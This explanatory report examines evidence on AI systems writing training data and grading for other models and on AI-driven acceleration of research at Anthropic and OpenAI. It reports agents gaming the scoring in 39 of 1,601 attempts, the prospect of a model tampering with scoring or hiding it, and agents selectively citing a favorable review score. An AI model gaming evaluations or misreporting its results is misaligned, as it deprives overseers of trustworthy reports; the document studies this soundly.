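Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

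The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%. If a method fails to improve even a single benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't score well by improving only the easiest ones.

The best method for each failure closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, and also improved the model's result on a held-out benchmark. In the detailed results, scores for following instructions fell for all ten repaired models, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic states in its summary of the study that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. The safeguard meant to reject harmful methods could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

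People supplied the measure of success. The team selected public benchmarks built by other researchers, after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each. A language model graded the answers on some benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered because when the agents optimised a single one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The agents had much more control within each training run. Their programs built the training examples and set the rules for which answers to favour, usually starting from the target model's own answers. This comes close to the third milestone, although the agents relied heavily on published methods and could use existing data. Human-made benchmarks then determined which of these AI-written training signals were kept.

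### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers for 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on a relevant failure. They had up to eight hours. The team implemented the researchers' ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

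The comparison favored the agents because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and learned from every score. The agents' best result for each failure is also likely to be partly luck, since it is the highest of many noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but an agent whose method failed that check could adjust it and try again.

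For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than the study's 28 participants.

Some of the headline figures make the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but this compares the agents' final result, averaged over several runs, with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

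The team then started the agents from a human idea in 30 new runs and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from repeated trial and error rather than from better initial ideas.

A later review found that the agents had tried to cheat on the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had just resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher model that tried harder to raise its score could tamper with the scoring or hide what it was doing.

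### A model writes training data for a stronger one

The same study includes the strongest 2026 evidence here on AI-made training material for a large commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method.

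It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the early model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic calls the new procedure roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal one. That figure is hard to interpret because the experiment measured only ten failures, and a company has to train a model to behave well in many other situations.

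The score also came from the same kind of test that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, an automated audit called Petri. In Petri, one model invents a situation that might provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model under test over several turns. A judge model then scores the conversation. In the audits of the smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. It was given an instruction that named the behaviour to look for and a rubric from 1 to 10.

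AI systems supplied both the training data and the individual test scenarios, but people had decided which failures mattered. This went further towards the third milestone than the main experiment did. It does not reach the fifth milestone, because Anthropic ran it as a study on an early version and did not release the resulting model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

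AI-written tests are clearly useful before a model's release because people can't think of every way it might fail. Anthropic describes a method called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for broad categories of user requests that reliably make a model act against its intended character. This description is not evidence that the method's results changed a release decision. To establish that, a developer would need to publish the failures that the AI-written tests found, when it found them, and what it did about them. Even then, the tests would not reach any of the six milestones unless the developer also used their scores in training.

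### Faster training with the same signal

AI can contribute substantially to its own training without affecting what the model learns to prefer. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. The models propose changes, and the system builds its next attempts on the higher-scoring versions.

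One target was a kernel, a small program that multiplies large grids of numbers and runs constantly while Gemini trains. The processor has to divide each grid into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the grid's shape and the hardware. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing the size. The evaluator timed the multiplication on Google's own chips, and the team set aside half of the grid shapes to test the finished rule.

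The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues point out that Gemini had therefore helped to speed up its own training. They also report that optimising the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering.

Changing the tile size alters the order in which the processor works through the multiplication but not the mathematical operation. Gemini's training signal stayed the same, with the same data and the same rules for favouring one output over another. People had also chosen speed as the goal and written the evaluator that measured it, so this work reaches none of the six milestones. A company-wide measure of AI's share of the work might still count it as an important contribution.

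In another project, AlphaEvolve changed a training signal, though not Gemini's. It was looking for ways to multiply 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers in fewer steps, using a program that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error score called a loss. AlphaEvolve added a penalty to the loss that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values, and changed other parts of the program. It found a method that needs 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. People still supplied the evaluator that determined which changes were kept. If a developer used a system like this to rewrite the code that scores a language model's answers, the AI would shape the model's training signal, and the quality of that signal would depend on the evaluator used to choose between versions of the code.

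## What do measurements taken inside AI companies show?

Published experiments on AI-written grading and training tasks mostly use small models. Evidence about the leading models has to come from the companies that build them, and Anthropic and OpenAI released several figures in 2026. Some are process indicators, which measure who or what does the work of AI development, such as the share of code a model writes. Others are outcome indicators, which measure the results, such as how fast new models improve.

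### Code written and research led

Anthropic's best-known process indicator is the share of merged code that Claude wrote, which was over 80% in May 2026. Merged code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase, so the share excludes discarded drafts.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the company, output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. If Claude wrote 80% of that engineer's current output, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. A high AI share therefore doesn't prove that people write less code than they used to.

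Anthropic's automation index covers research as well as code. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still supervises and approves the result.

Anthropic had its own models assign these ratings, so Claude helped measure how much work it does. A lenient rater would make the 26% too high. But leniency alone would explain the rise only if the rater became more lenient between February and August or the work records changed.

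*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who calculates that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 if the trend continued. That date depends on a guess about the shape of the curve, because a share that has reached 26% cannot double twice more without exceeding 100%.

OpenAI's main claim, made on 6 September 2026, is that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities.

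A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person a full working day. This is compatible with the September claim only because people direct the "intern". The agents' success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

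OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily anyway. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's usage came to $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000 a day. These figures measure how much computing the agents use, which is a poor guide to how much useful research results.

A survey question gets closer to the value. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, a team that was indifferent between those options would be getting an uplift of

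$$\frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.7$$

from the agents. The true figure implied by the answer is probably lower, since a team that loses 40% of its people keeps its computing power and may drop its least important projects first. In a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power.

### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to use Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has grown. Kwa (2026) first points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research.

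The Cobb–Douglas function, a formula that economists often use to combine different kinds of work, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose useful code rises by a factor $k$ while the researcher does the same amount of everything else. If coding has a weight of $s$ in research output, the uplift is

$$U = k^{s}.$$

The table gives the uplift for several invented combinations.

| Rise in useful code | Coding has a weight of 1/5 | Coding has a weight of 1/3 | Coding has a weight of 1/2 |
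| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 times | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

An eightfold rise in code could therefore correspond to an uplift of only 1.5 if coding matters little to the research. If three quarters of the new code is padding, the uplift could be as low as 1.1.

Kwa's own conclusion is much less sceptical. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and all the standard economic models he applies then give an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. The eightfold figure is therefore more informative than it first appears, but only if the assumption about quality holds. Anthropic gives a reason to doubt it by saying that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

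Even an accurate figure for individual researchers wouldn't give the speed-up for the whole company. If every researcher can prepare twice as many experiments but the company has the same number of chips, many of those experiments will have to wait. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

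### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

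METR's staff saw test scores, training records, computing budgets, headcounts, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to the scores since, then compared the slopes:

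$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}} = 1.9.$$

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15. Anthropic had therefore made roughly two years' worth of its previous progress in one year.

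Press accounts give different ranges for this estimate because METR reported several, and they describe different kinds of uncertainty.

| Estimate | What it describes |
| --- | --- |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of the benchmark scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Results from other reasonable ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.4 | The result with models from all developers included |
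| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence |

Infobae reports the range as 1.3 to 3, while Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports it as 1.1 to 2.9. Both are accurate. The lower end matters most because a figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, and the 95% interval does not include 1.1. The interval allows for chance variation under one method of analysis but not for the choice of method.

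METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR could not determine which explanation was right.

The result also depends on a few models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. The documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller Claude model, had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

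Those unreleased models help to rule out a simpler explanation, that progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos in 2026 and then continued at the old rate. Mythos is a family of larger models than Opus, Anthropic's previous best. thezvi writes that one could argue for a single jump using only the public models, but the unreleased ones kept improving too quickly for that. However, dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which also fits the data quite well. If that reading is right, the continuing acceleration is closer to a factor of 1.6 than 1.9, and some of the year's progress came from a single step up that may not recur.

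### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that more computing power, the usual explanation for faster progress, does not explain this case. Anthropic kept increasing the computing power it used to train its models, but that growth did not speed up when the models' scores rose faster. METR had expected a large acceleration to need a marked increase in some other input, because each further improvement tends to be harder to find.

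METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the increase in the rate of progress rather than all the research being done. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of current progress. This calculation assumes that the effects of different causes add up, which they may not. METR calls its estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

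Anthropic's staff told METR that people were using AI to work faster, and that AI systems were making few important contributions entirely by themselves. This is compatible with the automation index, because a person supervises even the 26% of work that Claude "leads". METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would halt progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

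### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on removed material, and METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers can see METR's conclusions about risk but can't check most of the key evidence behind them.

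Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and give competitors a roadmap, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

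That argument is reasonable for a particular training technique, but it is harder to apply to a figure such as the proportion of grading that people review, because a competitor would learn little from that figure about how to do the grading.

Outsiders should believe the redacted evidence only as far as they trust METR. One reason to trust it is that, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect the team's expectations. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic, which had given it access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. The finding comes from METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*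 (2026), which also considers whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own warning thresholds.

Even readers who trust METR still face uncertainty, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about the overall picture.

### Faster progress where answers can be checked

METR's most important caveat, reported by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, is that the acceleration may hold only for the kind of task in the benchmarks: "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on vaguer, "messy" tasks may not have accelerated as much, or at all.

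Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that have a good grader, and benchmarks need a grader too, so a company's benchmark index can overstate its overall progress. If the company doubled its rate of progress on coding and mathematics but made no progress at choosing a research direction, the index could still rise at twice the old rate.

If AI systems learned to write reliable grading for research plans, developers could use reinforcement learning to improve a model's planning, as they now do for coding. The acceleration could then spread to work that it may not have reached. Otherwise, the speed-up may stay within tasks that are already easy to check, however much code the models produce, so AI-written grading for harder problems is worth tracking separately.

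METR says its estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model changes real work.

On 20 November, METR published some direct evidence about harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on tasks related to AI research, including longer tasks than METR had used before and others that call for judgement.

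Two of the judgement tasks are directly relevant to grading. In one, the models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments, which have no answer key, and did worse than people.

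These results are some of the best evidence that AI systems can't yet take over the harder parts of testing and grading. They are consistent with the success of systems such as Absolute Zero, whose model wrote its own programming exercises. An exercise only needs to be solvable and fairly difficult, whereas a useful test has to reveal something that professional evaluators don't already know. However, METR tested only public models in November, and its work at Anthropic had shown that stronger ones existed. The staff of one organisation also judged usefulness, and they probably have high standards for tests.

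### Slower progress on real tasks?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks have given a badly misleading picture. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon with data from OpenAI and Google about the work their staff give to AI. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The forecasts imply that by 2027 AI systems will complete tasks that take people years. Naam argues that horizons on real work are far shorter and that the gap is widening.

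He attributes this to benchmarks selecting for tidy tasks. To put a task in an automatic test, someone has to define success precisely enough for a program to check it. That excludes much of what makes real work difficult, such as unclear instructions and goals that change halfway through.

Naam's strongest evidence is OpenAI's horizon at 80% success, which he says grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. At first this seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that success on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March. A rough calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose the chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

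$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{c}},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the agents succeed half the time and $c$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Treating OpenAI's two groups of tasks as typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives one curve for March and another for October.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
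| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but hardly more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported, and a few percentage points of error would change them considerably. Still, the choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold could lead to opposite conclusions about the same agents.

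For AI research, the success rate an agent needs to be useful depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. A 50% success rate is very useful if a program can test the result, because the agent can try again, but even 80% may save little time if a researcher needs an afternoon to check the work. The difficulty of grading therefore affects how useful a given time horizon is, as well as which tasks a model can train on.

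Naam's evidence does not refute METR's finding about Anthropic. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He also asked how much real work AI systems can complete, while METR asked how fast models were improving on benchmarks. Models could improve twice as fast as before and still be a long way from doing a researcher's job. Real tasks also change over time, so success rates will understate the improvement if researchers give their agents vaguer assignments as the agents improve.

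Naam challenges the inference that faster benchmark progress means AI will soon take over research. OpenAI's conclusion partly supports him, since the company describes the uplift as uneven and people as a core part of its research.

### Did progress speed up before AI could help much?

Faster progress is not in itself evidence that AI systems are improving themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, but not in the fourth. Progress may have sped up only in some abilities, or the fourth measure may have been too noisy to tell.

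Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to the past data for each measure, including a straight line, which means steady progress, and a hyperbola, which gets steeper and steeper. A more flexible curve often fits past data better because it follows random bumps, so Epoch AI compared how well each curve predicted data it had left out of the fitting. This is a fairer test than fitting a trend to every known point, but it requires enough data to leave some out.

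Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have developed this new kind of model without much help from AI. The study therefore gives an example of the alternative METR had to consider, in which one good idea speeds up progress.

METR bases its case that AI is the main cause on interviews and internal data as well as a rising curve, which makes the case stronger. But it compares progress since October 2025 with slower progress in a period that began in March 2024, and it thinks factors other than AI had a large effect at the start of the faster period. It also warns that growth at Anthropic may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. Either would mean that AI caused less of the apparent doubling.

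### Do any of these measurements record who writes the grading?

None of the published figures measures how much of the grading AI systems write. Neither the share of code that Claude wrote nor the 26% on the automation index separates grading from other work, though the ratings behind the index might. OpenAI's published success rates cover monitoring and launching training runs, and an AI system can do either well or badly without affecting what the training rewards.

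METR came closest to seeing the relevant records. Its summary of what Anthropic shared, which thezvi reproduces, includes internal benchmark scores with sample tasks and "rubric answers", and data on reinforcement learning. The summary has no information on who wrote the rubrics or whether anyone reviewed them before training. Anthropic redacted the detailed version, so METR may have seen this information but been unable to report it.

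The fifth milestone depends on the share of scored answers whose grading nobody had reviewed, and this is the most useful figure still missing. A company could publish it without revealing any rubrics, and an auditor with the access that METR had could check a sample.

OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. If a rule required only the kinds of figures published so far, outsiders still could not tell whether people or models had decided what training rewarded.

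## How strong must the evidence for a claim of self-improvement be?

Imagine a company announcing that its model designed the grading that trained its successor, and that the successor is better because of it. Before believing this, an outsider would want five things:

1. A record of who chose the problems, wrote the criteria, checked them and approved their use.
2. A comparison model trained on human-made grading, with the same starting point, problems and computing power.
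3. A held-out test, scored by someone or something that had no part in either kind of grading.
4. A count of all the attempts, including the ones that failed.
5. The same result from another training run, and preferably from another laboratory.

The EvoRubric experiments meet several of these requirements, but only for small models. An announcement like this one would probably concern a company's largest model.

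### A three-point lead

Say the model trained on human grading scores 52 on the held-out test, and the one trained on model grading scores 55. Each score has a standard error of 2, so if the company repeated the exercise, chance alone would usually move a score by a point or two and occasionally by four. Because both scores are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is larger than either:

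$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$$

The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −2.5 to 8.5 points. If the two kinds of grading were equally good, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would still appear in about 29% of such comparisons. The result therefore doesn't yet show that one kind is better, nor does it show that they are equal, because a true lead of 8 points would also fit.

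With $n$ training runs of each kind, the standard error of the average difference falls to $2.8/\sqrt{n}$. If the lead were still 3 points after four runs of each, the interval would run from 0.2 to 5.8, which barely excludes zero. The company would need about seven runs of each to have an 80% chance of a clear result when the true lead is 3 points. It could afford that with small models but probably not with its largest.

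The standard error may not cover all the ways luck can affect a score. A model that gets half of 625 test questions right has a standard error of 2 percentage points because another 625 questions would have given a slightly different score. A longer test reduces this error but doesn't show whether one of the models had a lucky training run. The company can only find that out by training more models.

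Selective reporting could produce the same three-point gain without any real improvement. If a model writes ten sets of criteria, all exactly as good as the human ones, and the company trains a model on each, the best of the ten will on average score about 3.1 points above their true level. A reader who sees only that run will think the model-written criteria are three points better. Another run with those criteria would probably score about 52.

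Differences in computing power can mislead in a similar way. Model grading is cheap, so a company may use it to score many more answers and train for longer, and the extra training could account for the whole lead. The company might reasonably reply that low cost is the advantage of model grading. It should then compare the two methods at equal total cost, including the cost of writing and applying the criteria, and claim only that model grading is better value.

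### Who did the work

Descriptions of AI's contribution are often too vague to meet the first requirement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI does not mention this in its 81-page system card, the document describing the new model and its safety tests. "Helped" could mean that Sol wrote the grading or that it restarted crashed jobs overnight.

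A precise figure can also be used to support a claim about something it doesn't measure. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a talk by Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region. He said that the share of model-building that Claude leads had risen to 26% in August, and that without intervention the next generation of models could be training themselves "without any human oversight", perhaps as early as 2027. But a person still supervises and approves the work that Claude leads, so even a share of 100% would not mean that human oversight had ended. Sellitto's forecast could still come true, but supporting it requires evidence about how much people supervise as well as how much Claude does.

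### Asking people how much AI helps

People who work with AI every day might seem well placed to judge how much it speeds them up. METR tested this in 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The effect of AI was

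$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1,$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Effect on completion time |
| --- | --- |
| Programmers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A job that would have taken the programmers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but felt to them like 80. Even after doing the work, they had barely corrected their expectations.

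Becker and colleagues had the programmers define each task before the coin flip because AI can inflate other measures of output. People using AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one job into several, which raises the count of lines or completed jobs even though they have done no more work. Anthropic's figure of an eightfold rise in merged code has this weakness. A comparison of gradings needs a similar precaution. The company should choose the training problems and the held-out test before any person or model writes criteria. Otherwise, the model could do well by grading only the problems that suit it.

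The slowdown is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also worked on projects they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is unhelpful elsewhere. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what happened is more likely to stay relevant, because it concerns people's judgement rather than the tools.

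METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in a February update that AI now reduced completion time by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both 95% intervals include zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second.

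METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made it harder to keep people in the trial. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it difficult to say how long any one task had taken.

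The same problem would probably be worse inside an AI company, where researchers rely on agents even more. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR thinks an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

Comparing AI-written grading with human-written grading is easier in one respect, because nobody has to give up their AI tools. The company only has to pay experts to write the human version, and pay them enough to make the comparison fair.

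Because trials are so difficult, METR also ran a survey, published in May 2026, that asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The two can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but if the display hardly matters to the project, the gain in value is small. The median answer was that AI made work three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

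Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been otherwise. Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown in a trial that was running at that time. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the two results could both be right, but the trial is a reason to be careful with the survey. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier results, reported smaller gains than any other group METR examined.

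METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR had also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools, much as OpenAI asked its researchers about headcount and computing power. The median answer was 29% of salary for one month of access. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some answers exceeded the person's entire estimated pay and employers get most of the benefit rather than employees. OpenAI's question avoids the second problem by asking about a team's resources, but nobody had to give anything up.

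METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or productivity specialists, who may be less biased than people judging their own work. Even a good survey of this kind would only show how useful people find AI, not whether model-written grading had made a successor model better.

### Asking experts to judge the work

Expert judgement is most useful for open-ended work that no program can score. Kirgis and colleagues devised a method they call shadow evaluation. An AI agent tries to answer the central question of a research paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't have seen the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

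They tried it with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and processors for experiments. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers.

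The authors rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The second agent had tested a handful of possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found that both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data, and had never started over.

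The agents also had an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the authors' objections. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The reviewer was also too generous, mostly rating the papers weak rejects when the experts rated them clear rejects. To measure how accurately it grades frontier research, someone would have to give it good papers too.

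Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this in their final reports as important context, although the other tools were much more critical. A company could make the same mistake of emphasizing a favorable score when it reports its own results, so it should choose the scorer for the held-out test before seeing any scores. The scorer also needs to differ from the training grader, since closely related graders tend to miss the same errors.

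The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model or its software. But they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger ones have appeared since. The rejections are therefore good evidence about those agents in mid-2026 but weak evidence about what a leading company's internal models can do now.

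Experts don't reliably forecast such results either. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators before sharing any results, and nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents fixed all but one of the technical problems they ran into.

Anonymous peer review would keep graders from knowing that AI wrote the paper, but its decisions are noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, twenty of them have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to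 a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. That result is much easier to interpret because the number of submissions is known.

### When a company says it hasn't happened

A claim that AI is not yet automating research needs evidence too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this.

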